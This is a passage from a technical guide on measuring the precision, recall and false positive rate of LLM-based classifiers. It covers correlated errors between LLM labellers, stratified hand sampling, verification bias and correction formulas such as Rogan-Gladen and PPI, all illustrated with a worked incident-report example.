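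Another reply is that human answer keys have a ceiling too. Soboroff agrees that people make mistakes and disagree with one another, but argues that search engines are supposed to match human judgement. This argument is strong for incident reports, since the category exists only because people defined it. The ceiling is also less of a problem than it sounds, because an imperfect key can still show which of two weaker systems is better if its errors are unrelated to theirs.

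The defenders' evidence about rankings is strongest when all the systems are equally related to the labeller, and weaker when only some are related to it, as Balog and colleagues' results show. People can also exploit a known labeller. Clarke and Dietz, in *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* (2024), describe a search system designed to score well with the automatic judge in a TREC evaluation. It came fifth under automatic labels and 28th under human ones. A team that keeps revising its prompt to agree with an LLM labeller could unintentionally build a classifier that also scores better on the LLM's labels than on human ones.

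The defenders of LLM labels generally do not claim that the absolute scores are right, and those are what the incident team needs.

### Changing the prompt, the model or the panel

Rewording the prompt is the easiest remedy and probably the weakest. Kohli tried different wording and a different order of answers, and the effective number of votes stayed at about 2.2. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced it to 1.94, because they tended to reason toward the same mistakes. This experiment changed the prompt for all nine models at once, so it doesn't measure the overlap between one model's answers to two prompts, but there is little reason to expect that overlap to be smaller than the overlap between different models. A new prompt does help when the old one is at fault, for example if the classifier's prompt never says that a lawsuit alone is not an incident.

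A stronger labeller makes fewer mistakes, which limits how many false alarms it can hide. But its remaining mistakes may overlap more with the classifier's, as Kim and colleagues found for accurate models in general. A stronger labeller is also not necessarily more impartial. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* that the more capable of 20 models were often no fairer to other models' answers, and some were less fair. Having the judges compare answers on one quality at a time reduced the bias by 31.5% on average.

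Using another developer's model is worthwhile but adds less independence than one might expect. In Kohli's panel, the average correlation was 0.44 between models from the same developer and 0.39 between models from different developers. The three most correlated pairs each combined models from different developers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60.

Panels of several models have the same weakness. With one model from each of the seven developers, the effective number of votes fell to 1.93. Weighting the votes by accuracy, or estimating each model's error rates from the pattern of agreement, recovered at most 11% of the accuracy the panel lost through correlated errors. The best single model did better than the panel on three of the four datasets, but a team without human labels would not know which model was best.

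A panel's answers tend to be more reliable when its models agree. On the 319 sentence pairs where all nine models gave the same answer, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, and on the rest the majority was wrong 36.9% of the time. A panel is therefore a reasonable way to choose which articles people should read first. But a unanimous "no" isn't proof, because the models' unanimous answers were wrong hundreds of times more often than they would be if their errors were independent.

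A more direct solution is to give the labeller more information than the classifier. If the classifier sees only the headline and the first 300 words, the labeller can have the full article, later reports on the same event and the official findings. Missing context then no longer causes both to make the same errors. The extra material should be evidence about the event, not the classifier's output.

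The team can also check for dependence by scoring every classifier with every labeller. Awuni and colleagues explain that comparing one judge's scores for different systems mixes bias with real differences in quality, so the right comparison is between different judges' scores for the same system. Suppose a classifier built on one developer's model has a measured false positive rate of 1.0% with a labeller from that developer and 2.0% with one from another. If the two labellers are about equally strict, the most likely explanation is that the classifier and the first labeller share errors. The check cannot reveal mistakes that all the models make, like those on the 51 sentence pairs in Kohli's test. Finding those takes a person who has not seen any of the answers.

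### Jobs that the same model can still do

The model under test can safely help find candidates. The team might ask it for articles that resemble incidents but probably aren't, or have it rank the pool so that people read the most doubtful articles first. This isn't circular as long as an independent labeller decides each label and the team still draws its random sample from the whole pool.

Soboroff also suggests using the model to look for mistakes in people's labels after they have finished. He warns against asking an assessor whether they meant the opposite answer, because people tend to trust the computer. It would be safer to send the disputed articles to a second person, mixed with undisputed ones.

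The classifier's own rejections can count as negatives if people read every article it flags. Suppose they read all 570 flagged articles in the pool, find that 390 are false alarms, and accept the 19,130 rejections without reading them. The false positive rate is then 390/(390 + 19,130), or 2.0%, and precision within the pool is 31.6%. Both are correct, because the 20 hidden positives among the rejections make almost no difference to such a large total. The circular test in the first section failed because it left out the flagged articles. The readers should not know which articles the classifier flagged, so the team needs to mix in some of the rejected ones.

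The classifier found all 180 incident reports that the readers confirmed, so its recall would seem to be 100%. The team has to use its labelled positives to measure recall instead.

The team should also keep the unread rejections in the calculation. Kohn and colleagues describe a study of abdominal pain as a sign of appendicitis that included only the 1,366 children who had surgery. Pain in the lower right side was present in 96% of the children with appendicitis and 95% of those without, so it appeared useless as a sign, but doctors had rarely operated on children without that pain.

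## Checking a sample by hand and correcting the scores

People who have not seen any model's answer are the best check on the labels, but they read too slowly to check the whole pool. The team in the worked example therefore has to choose which articles to read, then calculate scores that account for the ones nobody read.

### Reading the flagged articles first

Precision is the share of flagged documents that are true positives, so the team can measure it by reading only flagged documents. This requires no negative set, estimate of prevalence or assumption about how incidents get into a database. Reading all 570 flagged documents, as in the last section, would take about 48 hours at five minutes each and give the true precision within the pool, 180/570 or 31.6%.

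Checking a random 200 of the 570 would take about 17 hours. The sample should include about 63 incident reports, which would give a precision of 31.5%, with a 95% interval from about 25% to 38%. The team would also have 63 confirmed positives that no database listed and 137 false alarms that show where the prompt goes wrong. If the team then revises the prompt, it has to measure precision again on a fresh sample of what the new prompt flags.

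An overall figure can hide large differences between types of document. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, Lambros and Wilson (2026) had three LLMs sort 6,639 reports of security problems and harms involving AI into 20 risk categories. Hand checks put precision at 93% for the best categories and 13% for the worst, which covers attacks on the stores of embeddings that many AI systems search. One category had a single check, so its 90% interval ran from 3% to 78%. All 323 precision checks used reports from technical vulnerability databases, so precision was never measured on the 342 reports from a database of AI controversies. The incident team would have a similar gap if its 200 articles included hardly any from local newspapers.

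### How little a clean sample proves

To find the incidents that the classifier missed, people have to read a random sample of the articles it rejected. Positives are so rare among those articles that most samples contain none.

If a share m of the rejected articles are positive, the chance that a random sample of n of them contains no positives is about (1 − m)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for m gives roughly 3/n, known as the rule of three. If a sample of 500 contains no positives, m could still be as high as 3/500, or 0.6%, which is about 115 of the 19,130 rejected articles. The classifier found 180 hidden positives, so its recall on hidden positives could be as low as 180/(180 + 115), or 61%.

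The true number of missed incidents in the example is 20, or 0.1% of the rejected articles. A sample of 500 would usually give one of these results:

| Positives found in the 500 | Chance of this result | Estimated misses in all 19,130 | Estimated recall on hidden positives (true 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59% | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 32% | 38 | 82% |
| 2 | 8% | 77 | 70% |

Each positive found in the sample stands for 38 articles, so none of the likely estimates is close to the truth. Reading 3,000 rejected articles would take 250 hours and turn up about three positives, and recall could still be anywhere from about 76% to 98%. The 300 labelled positives give a narrower interval (86% to 93%) with no reading, but only if those positives resemble the hidden ones. Sampling the rejected articles doesn't require that assumption, so it is a useful check for gross failure. In the skewed version of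 the example, where the classifier missed 80 hidden incidents, a sample of 500 would contain at least one of them 88% of the time.

A much smaller sample gives almost no information about recall. Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026), in *Towards More Granular Reasoning*, used GPT-4.1 to match passages from online platforms' terms and conditions to the categories of an EU database of content moderation decisions. One person then read 60 passages to which the model had assigned a category and 15 to which it had assigned none. The reader agreed that 37 of the 60 belonged in some category and found no misses among the 15, which makes precision 61.7% and recall 100%. The researchers say that the 15 passages support little inference about recall. Finding no misses in 15 passages is compatible with a miss rate of up to 18%.

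### How SciLitBench checked its rejections

*SciLitBench* reports one of the more careful audits of this kind, with enough detail to work out what the results imply. The researchers were reviewing the literature on automating literature reviews, and their search returned 42,981 records. They labelled 2,000 by hand, found 52 relevant ones, and used 1,800 of the labelled records to compare ways of combining LLMs. They wanted the highest precision possible without missing any relevant record. The rule they chose flagged a record if at least three of five strong configurations marked it relevant, or at least four of ten more lenient ones did. On the 1,800 records, this rule had 100% recall and 27.5% precision.

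That perfect recall is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the 1,800 records contained at most 52 relevant ones, and finding all 52 is compatible with a true recall of 94%. The researchers also picked this combination because it missed nothing on those records, so it would probably do a little worse on new ones.

They then ran it on the other 40,981 records. It flagged 4,165, and a person read them all. It rejected the remaining 36,816, which saved about 90% of the reading. To check the rejections, someone read a random 500 of them and found two relevant records, an error rate of 0.4%. The researchers describe this as a low false-negative rate, and it is low as a share of the rejected records.

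However, 0.4% of 36,816 is about 147 relevant records, and the 95% interval runs from 18 to about 530. The project had found 1,819 relevant records, so it found 93% of the relevant literature if it missed 147, but only 77% if it missed 530. A reader who sees "perfect recall" and "0.4%" could easily think that almost nothing was missed.

The 0.4% of labels that are wrong may matter for some uses, but they do little harm when the rejected records serve as negative examples. For instance, a classifier with 90% recall and a 2% false positive rate would appear to have a false positive rate of about 2.4%. The researchers call these labels "silver" and reserve "gold" for records that a person has read.

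Only 2.6% of the 2,000 hand-labelled records were relevant, compared with at least 4.3% of the other 40,981, and chance alone cannot explain a gap this large. The 2,000 may not have been representative, or the annotator may have been more willing to mark records as relevant when the models had already flagged them, which would have inflated both precision and the total of 1,819.

### Sampling by score

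Reading some flagged and some rejected articles is a simple form of stratified sampling, which means dividing a collection into groups and sampling each group separately. If the classifier gives scores, the team can divide the rejected articles further and read more of those just below the threshold, where most misses should be. If an LLM outputs only yes or no, the team can get a rough score by, for example, running it ten times on each article and taking the share of yes outputs.

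The Reserve Bank of Australia tested this on notes from its meetings with firms, as described in *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (Gray, Lattimore and colleagues, 2025). A small language model scored how likely each paragraph was to be about wages. Only 7% of paragraphs scored above 0.9, so a random sample of 600 would have included about 42 of them. The researchers instead split the paragraphs into ten bands by score, drew 60 from each, and weighted each sampled paragraph by its band's share of the whole collection. The lowest band held about 70% of the paragraphs, so each paragraph sampled from it counted ten times as much as one from the top band.

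In a simulation with 400,000 paragraphs and 1,000 repeated samples, both designs gave the right recall on average, but the spread of the recall estimates was 0.034 with random sampling and 0.014 with the bands. (The paper labels these figures variances, but they match standard deviations.) A random sample would have needed about 3,500 paragraphs to estimate recall as reliably as the banded sample of 600. The spread of the precision estimates fell much less, from 0.045 to 0.036.

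The size of the gain depends on whether the score really sorts the misses. Suppose the 20 missed incidents in the worked example lie in three bands:

| Score band of the rejected articles | Articles | Missed incidents | Articles read | Each one read counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 630 | 14 | 300 | 2.1 |
| Middle | 3,500 | 4 | 100 | 35 |
| Lowest | 15,000 | 2 | 100 | 150 |

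A typical audit would find seven incidents in the top band and none below it, for an estimate of 7 × 2.1, or about 15. That is much closer to the true total of 20 than the 0 or 38 that a random sample of 500 articles would usually give. But about one audit in 75 would find an incident in the lowest band, which would add 150 to the estimate. Including such cases, the standard error is 21 missed incidents, compared with 27 for the random sample. If all 20 missed incidents had been in the top band, the standard error would have been about 5.

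Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, reached a similar conclusion on chatbot comparisons and question-answering systems for which they already had all the human labels. As a simple starting point, they recommend splitting the items into score bands, sampling each band in proportion to its size, and taking the weighted average of the human labels. Putting more labels into some bands than others sometimes reduced the error a lot, but increased it when the model was confident about items on which human judgements varied widely.

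Proportional sampling suits their task because they want an average and neither answer is rare. It would be a poor way to look for missed incidents, because 78% of the reading would go to the lowest band. The team can concentrate on articles near the threshold but still read a few hundred from the lowest band, since only those can reveal incidents that the model confidently rejects.

Whatever the sampling design, the team should weight the counts of true and false positives first, then calculate precision and recall from the weighted totals. Averaging the F-measures of the individual bands gives a different and usually meaningless figure.

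### When people check flagged documents more often than rejected ones

Suppose a team reads all 570 flagged articles but only 500 of the rejected ones, or one in 38, and finds one missed incident among those 500. If it calculates its scores from just these 1,070 articles, recall on the hidden positives is 180/181, or 99%, which is much too high. The false positive rate is 390/(390 + 499), or 44%, which is 22 times the true rate.

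Medical researchers call this partial verification bias. It arises when doctors give the definitive test mostly to patients whose screening result was abnormal. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, it makes estimates of sensitivity too high and estimates of specificity too low.

The standard remedy, which Begg and Greenes devised, scales each group back up to its full size. Let F and G be the numbers of flagged and rejected documents, u the share of positives among the flagged documents that people checked, and v the same share among the rejected ones they checked. Then:

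recall = F u / (F u + G v)

false positive rate = F (1 − u) / (F (1 − u) + G (1 − v))

*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an example with 500 patients. A scan looks abnormal in 100 of them, 75 of those have a biopsy, and 50 turn out to have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy and 5 have cancer. Counting only the patients with biopsies, sensitivity is 50/55, or 91%, and specificity is 35/60, or 58%. Scaling up each group's biopsy results to all its patients gives about 67 cancers among the abnormal scans and 50 among the normal ones. Sensitivity is then 57% and specificity 91%, so the uncorrected figures wrongly suggest that the test's sensitivity is higher than its specificity.

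For the incident team, u is 180/570 and v is 1/500. The corrected false positive rate is 2.0%, which is right. The corrected recall is 82%, but this figure again depends on a single article.

Cronin and Vickers mainly argue that the correction cannot make an estimate reliable when the estimate depends on a few missed cases. Corrected sensitivity would have been 77% if the 40 biopsies of patients with normal scans had found two cancers, 87% if they had found one, and 100% if they had found none. Cronin and Vickers also found a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% because it had no false negatives. One false negative would have reduced that figure to 70%.

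In a simulated screening study of 5,000 people, 10% had the definitive test. The true AUC was 0.75, but the corrected estimates from five repetitions ranged from 0.55 to 0.85. They were about as precise as estimates from a study of 100 people who had all had the test.

The correction also assumes that nothing except the classifier's answer affected which documents people checked. If the readers chose rejected articles with alarming headlines, they would find more misses than in a random sample, and scaling up their count would overestimate the total.

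A team comparing several classifiers needs to divide the pool more finely. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes how to apply the Begg-Greenes method to three screening tests at once, and the same approach works for two prompts. The team divides the pool into articles flagged by both prompts, only the original, only the new one, and neither. It then takes a random sample from each group and scales the results up to the size of that group.

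### Checking only the disagreements

Re-reading only the documents where a classifier and a set of labels disagree will find errors, since one of the two must be wrong, but the corrections can only raise the classifier's score. Re-reading only the labelled positives that the classifier missed has the same fault.

Suppose a test set has 1,000 articles. The classifier is wrong about 100 of them and the labels are wrong about 40, with 10 mistakes in common. The classifier and the labels disagree on 90 + 30 = 120 articles, so the measured accuracy is 88%. A reader who checks those 120 without error corrects 30 labels and raises the score to 91%. The score was slightly below the true accuracy of 90% and is now slightly above it, because the 10 shared mistakes still count as correct answers. If the classifier's answers also sway the reader on 10 of the 90 articles it got wrong, the score rises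 to 92%.

*Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (Dobrovolskyi, 2026) reports this type of check on a model that sorts documents by the sensitive information they contain. Two reviewers labelled 200 documents without seeing the existing labels or the model's answers, with a reported agreement of 197 out of 200. The model disagreed with the existing labels on 25 of the 200 documents, an accuracy of 87.5%. After a second look, the reviewers ruled that 15 of these disagreements were labelling errors.

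The published accuracy after this step is 90.8% on 195 documents, with five ambiguous ones left out. This is inconsistent with the ten remaining errors, which would give 94.9%. Either way, the second review could only raise the model's score. Using the reviewers' own blind labels for all 200 documents would have been fairer, because those labels could also have revealed mistakes that the model shared with the original labels.

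Madureira, Niekler and colleagues (2026), in *How Loud Rumbles Hit Newsstands*, tested an LLM that picks out German news articles about actual landslides. On 450 articles with human labels, its precision was 86.5% and its recall 97.3%. The researchers then re-read the 40 false positives and judged only five to be clearly irrelevant. The other 35 were mislabelled or at least on topic, such as articles discussing landslide risk. Counting all 35 as correct would raise precision to 98%, but the researchers kept the original figure and considered the extra articles tolerable for their purpose.

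The 98% depends on a wider definition that nobody applied to the other articles. The LLM rejected 146 articles that the annotators had also called irrelevant. If articles about landslide risk count as positives, some of those 146 may be misses, which would put recall below 97.3%.

Medical researchers call this practice discrepancy analysis, in which a third test settles the cases where a new test and the reference disagree. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a review of methods for judging tests without a perfect reference, notes that discrepancy analysis is typically not recommended because its estimates are biased. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* retested 86 disagreements with a third test, which agreed with the new system in 55 of them. The paper reported this result but did not change any labels, because the third test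 was also imperfect and was used only on disagreements.

The incident team can do better with little extra work. It can re-read all 120 disagreements and a random 88 of the 880 agreements, then count each of those 88 ten times. The 88 are expected to include one shared mistake, which represents the 10 in the full set.

### Who reads, and what they know

Reviewers should not know the classifier's answer, for the reasons given in the last section. Lambros and Wilson's reviewer labelled each of 1,200 reports from its text alone, then saw the three models' votes and made a final decision. Lambros and Wilson explain that the blind step keeps the models' mistakes out of the human labels. This works only if the team keeps the first label, because a reviewer who changes it after seeing the votes may be deferring to the models. Recording both labels shows how often the reviewer changed one.

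A single reader also misses things. Gray and colleagues compared one expert's labels with the consensus of three. The expert almost never called a paragraph relevant when the consensus did not (99% precision) but missed 9% of the relevant ones. If the expert's own vote was part of the consensus, the true disagreement is probably larger. Ranucci and colleagues had only one annotator, so they could not measure agreement. They treat their labels as a check by a single reader instead of a gold standard.

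In *SciLitBench*, the same annotator labelled 250 records again after 8 to 12 weeks and gave the same answer for 99.6% of them. This shows that the annotator was consistent, but a second person might have read the criteria differently.

High agreement can mean very little when positives are rare. If two people read the same 500 rejected articles and each finds one incident, but not the same one, they still agree on 498 articles, or 99.6%. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is about zero here. In *SciLitBench*, kappa was 0.992 for the same percentage because the sample had a more even mix of relevant and irrelevant records. For a sample of rejected articles, the number of positives each reader found and the number they both found are more informative.

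Articles wrongly labelled positive are the bigger danger in such a sample. A reader who wrongly labels one of 500 rejected articles as positive is very accurate, but that one mistake adds 38 incidents to the estimate of what the classifier missed. A second person should therefore check every positive found among the rejected articles, mixed with other articles so that it doesn't stand out.

### Two ways to correct an LLM labeller's scores

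If the classifier flags 390,000 articles instead of 570, people can read only a tiny share of them. The team can have an LLM label a large set, then use either of two formulas to correct its total with a sample labelled by people.

The older one comes from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on estimating how common a disease is with an imperfect test. Let t be the true share of positives in a set, p the share that the labeller accepts, and R and S the labeller's recall and specificity. The labeller accepts a share R of the positives and 1 − S of the negatives:

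p = t R + (1 − t)(1 − S)

Solving for t gives the Rogan-Gladen estimate:

t = (p + S − 1) / (R + S − 1)

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) doesn't use the labeller's error rates. It measures how much the labeller overcounts on a sample that people have also labelled, and subtracts that from its total. If the labeller accepts a share p′ of the sample and people accept a share h:

t = p − (p′ − h)

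A refinement called PPI++ estimates t as h + λ(p − p′), where the weight λ controls how much the labeller's results adjust the human figure h. It picks the λ that makes the estimate most precise, so a less useful labeller has less influence.

In the worked example, suppose the labeller has a recall of 95% and a specificity of 80% on the 570 flagged articles. It accepts 249 of them, so the team would report a precision of 43.7%, although the true figure is 31.6%. People label a random 200 of the articles and accept 63 (31.5%). The labeller accepts 60 of those 63 and 27 of the other 137, so its estimated recall is 60/63, or 95.2%, and its estimated specificity is 110/137, or 80.3%. In total it accepts 87 of the 200 (43.5%), 12 points more than the people do.

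| Method | Estimated precision within the pool (true 31.6%) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| LLM labels alone | 43.7% | not meaningful, because the estimate is biased |
| Human labels of 200 articles alone | 31.5% | 2.7 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | (0.437 + 0.803 − 1) / (0.952 + 0.803 − 1) = 31.7% | 2.7 points |
| PPI | 43.7% − 12.0% = 31.7% | 2.1 points |
| PPI++, with λ = 0.66 | 31.5% + 0.66 × 0.2% = 31.6% | 1.9 points |

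All the corrected estimates are close to the truth, but Rogan-Gladen is no more precise than using the human labels alone. PPI++ is roughly as precise as using twice as many human labels without the LLM.

This matches the comparison by Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*. They proved that PPI has lower variance than Rogan-Gladen in large samples, and that for yes-or-no labels, PPI++ with the best λ is as precise as any method that uses the same information. In their simulations, PPI also had less bias in small samples.

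In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) prefer Rogan-Gladen because it can stay accurate when the mix of documents changes. Suppose the team reuses an older human-labelled sample in which 60% of the articles were incident reports. The labeller accepts 65% of that sample, so it overcounts by only 5 points, and PPI lowers the 43.7% estimate only to 38.7%. Rogan-Gladen still gives 31.6%, because the labeller's recall and specificity are the same in both sets. Rogan-Gladen can also use the 300 labelled positives to estimate recall, so more of the human checking can go to specificity. Lee and colleagues recommend a small pilot sample to find out which of the two rates adds more uncertainty.

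Any correction helps less when the human sample is already well designed. After Liu and colleagues split their items into ten score bands, the best fixed correction reduced the mean squared error by only 1.0% to 5.3% in their main experiments. Using human labels to plan the sample can also make the intervals unreliable. In one set of tests, Liu and colleagues used a pilot batch of labels to decide how many more to collect in each band, then included the pilot labels in the final estimate. Their 95% intervals contained the true value 88% to 94% of the time.

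### When the corrections go wrong

Rogan-Gladen divides by R + S − 1, known as Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect labeller and 0 for one that guesses. The smaller J is, the more the formula magnifies sampling errors. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends reporting J before any corrected score. PPI++ works better with a weak labeller because it can lower λ and rely more on the human labels.

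When positives are rare, even a good labeller's false positives can make up a large share of the cases it labels positive. In *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) apply the formula to a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant women in East Africa (5.3%) tested positive for HIV. The rapid test has a specificity of about 97%, so false positives could explain more than half of the 12, and the corrected figure is 2.4%. But its standard error is 3.7 points, mainly because specificity was estimated from only 32 women without HIV.

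The incident team would have the same problem if it used the formula to count hidden positives in the whole pool. With a recall of 95% and a specificity of 99%, the labeller accepts 1.95% of the pool, and the formula correctly gives 1.0%, or 200 articles. A measured specificity of 98.5% would instead give 96 articles, and 98% would give a negative number. Edwards and colleagues treat impossible results as a sign that the error rates do not fit the data, perhaps because the rates come from a different population. The original method for putting an interval around the estimate also performs poorly, according to *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*, so the team should use a newer method, such as the one from Lee and colleagues.

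The most tempting mistake is to reuse the labeller's error rates from one prompt to correct the scores of another. Suppose the team measures the labeller's specificity as 80% on articles flagged by the original prompt, then applies that figure to a new prompt whose false alarms look more like real incidents, where the specificity is only 70%. Both prompts have a true precision of 32%, but the formula estimates the new prompt's precision as 41%.

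Fiedler tested this kind of reuse on exam questions, with an LLM judging the answers of two other models. On biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's. When the same error rates were used for both models, the comparison favoured the wrong model with high confidence. Labelling a separate sample by hand for each classifier fixes this, but removes much of Rogan-Gladen's cost advantage.

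### Correcting a false positive rate

Both formulas estimate the share of positives in a set. A false positive rate is a share of the negatives, so the team has to build it from two counts:

false positive rate = flagged documents × (1 − precision) / number of negatives

In the worked example, the false positive rate is 570 × 0.684 / 19,500, or 2.0%. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the precision estimate. The sample of 200 flagged articles gave an interval of 25% to 38% for precision, so the false positive rate is between about 1.8% and 2.2%. Labelling a random 1,000 articles from the pool, as suggested in an earlier section, took five times the work and gave a wider interval, 1.3% to 3.1%, because that sample contained only about 20 false alarms.

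Missed incidents barely affect the false positive rate, which would be 2.00% if the classifier missed none and 2.01% if it missed 115. A team that needs only this rate should spend its reading time on flagged articles, and one that needs recall should spend it on rejected ones.

An LLM labeller can help count false alarms, but the team must measure its error rates on the flagged articles, which can differ greatly from those on the whole pool. When the labeller and the classifier shared some of their errors in the last section, the labeller accepted 110 of the 390 false alarms as positives. Its specificity was 99% over all the negatives but only 72% on the ones the classifier had flagged, and its labels put precision within the pool at 50.2%. The Rogan-Gladen correction with the 99% figure changes this to 52%, which implies a false positive rate of 1.4%. With the 72% figure and the labeller's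 recall on the flagged positives, the correction gives the true values, a precision of 31.6% and a false positive rate of 2.0%.

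## From test-set scores to precision in real use

People who use a classifier's output want to know how many of the flagged documents will be genuine. The best way to find out is to read a sample, as in the last section, but that works only once the classifier has run on the collection. To forecast precision on a new archive, a team has to calculate it from test results, but the test set almost never has the same mix of positives and negatives as the archive.

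### Calculating precision for any class ratio

Let π be the prevalence in a collection, r the classifier's recall and f its false positive rate. Correctly flagged positives make up π r of the collection, and false alarms make up (1 − π) f, so:

precision = π r / (π r + (1 − π) f)

In the worked example, π is 2.5%, r is 90% and f is 2%. True positives make up 2.25% of all cases and false positives 1.95%, so precision is 2.25/4.20, or 53.6%.

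Many teams test on equal numbers of each class instead. Given the 300 labelled positives and 300 random negatives, the classifier flags 270 of the positives and about 6 of the negatives, for a precision of 270/276, or 97.8%. This is higher than the same classifier's precision on the corpus because the test set has only one negative for each positive, compared with 39 in the corpus. The same problem arises in medical studies that recruit equal numbers of sick and healthy people. *Calculating Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values for Correlated Eye Data* advises against computing precision directly from such a study, and recommends using the formula with the real prevalence.

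The next table applies the formula to a classifier with 90% recall:

| Prevalence | Precision if f is 1% | Precision if f is 2% | Precision if f is 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (balanced test set) | 98.9% | 97.8% | 96.8% |
| 10% | 90.9% | 83.3% | 76.9% |
| 2.5% (the corpus) | 69.8% | 53.6% | 43.5% |
| 0.5% | 31.1% | 18.4% | 13.1% |

Tripling the false positive rate lowers precision by two points on the balanced set and by 26 points in the corpus. On a balanced test, a mediocre classifier therefore looks almost as precise as a good one.

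Precision falls less when the false positive rate is very low. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) describes a spam filter with a false positive rate of 0.82%. Its precision is 99.18% on a balanced set and would be 86.36% if 5% of messages were spam. At the 2.5% prevalence of the incident corpus, it would be about 75%.

Huang, Wan and Ou (2026) checked the formula on real data in *Prevalence Determines Precision*. Their detector looks for economic announcements by flagging sharp moves in stock-futures prices, and they used official calendars to check which flags were real. Precision was 100% on the US central bank's meeting dates, all of which had an announcement, and 91% on the first Friday of each month, when jobs figures usually come out. On the run of business days when inflation figures might appear, only 10.5% of days had an announcement, and precision was 18.3%.

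The formula gave 17.7% for the third set, whereas averaging the first two results would have predicted 95.5%. The 17.7% wasn't quite a forecast, because the formula used the detector's recall on the third set itself, which was about 66%, compared with 90% on the first. Using 90% would have given 23%, still far closer to the actual result than 95.5%. The detector also had a coding error that made it flag about 36% of ordinary moments. Testing it on the central bank's dates could not have exposed the error, because those dates included no negatives.

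### Which scores change with the class ratio

Recall depends only on the positives and the false positive rate only on the negatives, so adding more negatives of the same kind changes neither. Precision, accuracy and the F-measure combine the two classes, so they change even when the classifier does not:

| Measure | 300 positives, 300 random negatives | Whole corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 90% |
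| False positive rate | 2% | 2% |
| Balanced accuracy | 94% | 94% |
| Accuracy | 94% | 97.8% |
| Precision | 97.8% | 53.6% |
| F-measure | 93.8% | 67.2% |
| Matthews correlation coefficient | 0.88 | 0.68 |

*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends the third measure for choosing an LLM labeller because it does not depend on prevalence. The measure is less suitable for choosing a classifier for rare documents because, like the AUC, it gives recall and specificity equal weight. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) also falls a long way here, despite its reputation for coping with imbalanced data.

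A change in class ratio can also reverse the ranking of two classifiers. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (Brabec, Komárek and colleagues, 2020) shows this for the F-measure and for the area under the precision-recall curve. In the worked example, the original prompt has an F-measure of 93.8% on the balanced set, and the stricter prompt, with 80% recall, has 88.6%. In the corpus, the figures are 67.2% and 80.0%. The order reverses when prevalence drops below about 10%, so an F-measure reported without a class ratio is close to meaningless. Brabec and colleagues suggest plotting the F-measure against prevalence.

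The test set does not need to have the real class ratio. *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018) advised matching the two ratios as closely as possible, though it also gave the formula for cases where that is impractical. Brabec and colleagues, two of whom wrote the earlier paper, later argued against discarding data to match the ratio. To reach one positive in 39 examples, a team with 1,000 labelled negatives would have to drop all but 26 of its 300 positives, which would make its estimate of recall much worse.

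They showed how discarding images adds error, using an image classifier that looks for a type of lizard present in about one test image in a thousand. To estimate precision at one in a hundred, they randomly discarded most of the images without the lizard, and repeated this 30 times. The resulting precision-recall curves varied widely, although each test still had about 5,000 images. Keeping all the images and applying the formula avoided this extra error.

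### The same models on 800 records and on 119,695

*High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles*, the study of 23 Cochrane reviews described in the first section, tested five models from 2024 at two class ratios. The researchers chose prompts on 800 records, which they call a balanced set. It contained the 271 records that the reviews had included and 23 randomly chosen excluded records from each review, so about a third were eligible. They then ran each model's best prompt on all 119,695 records, of which one in 442 was eligible.

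| Model | Recall, 800 records | Recall, all records | False positive rate, 800 records | False positive rate, all records | Precision, 800 records | Precision, all records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81.9% | 82.3% | 3.4% | 1.8% | 92.5% | 9.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 76.0% | 75.6% | 5.7% | 2.4% | 87.3% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o | 91.1% | 90.4% | 10.4% | 5.1% | 81.8% | 3.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 87.1% | 84.1% | 32.5% | 22.4% | 57.8% | 0.8% |
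| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | 100% | 60.7% | 58.1% | 45.8% | 0.4% |

Recall hardly changed, as expected, because both sets contain the same 271 eligible records, but precision fell sharply. Someone using Claude Sonnet 3.5 would expect from the first result to read about one irrelevant paper for every 12 eligible ones, but would actually read about nine irrelevant papers for every eligible one.

The paper's abstract understates how far precision fell for pairs of models. On the 800 records, the best pairs with perfect recall had a precision of 45.8%, and the abstract gives 14.5% as the corresponding figure for all records. But the pair with 14.5% precision had a recall of only 69%, and the pairs that kept perfect recall had a precision of about 0.4%.

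The false positive rate also fell for every model, although a change in class ratio alone should leave it unchanged. With Claude Sonnet 3.5's figures from the 800 records, the formula would have given a precision of 5.2%, about half the true figure. For GPT-4o, it would have given 1.9%, when the true figure was 3.8%.

The likely cause is how they chose the excluded records. The largest search returned 20,319 records and the smallest 189, but each supplied 23 excluded records. Each one from the largest search represented about 883 records and each one from the smallest about 8, yet all counted equally. Small searches tend to be narrow, so their excluded records probably resemble the eligible ones more closely. Any test set that takes the same number of negatives from each source has this problem.

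### Weighting mixed negatives back to the corpus

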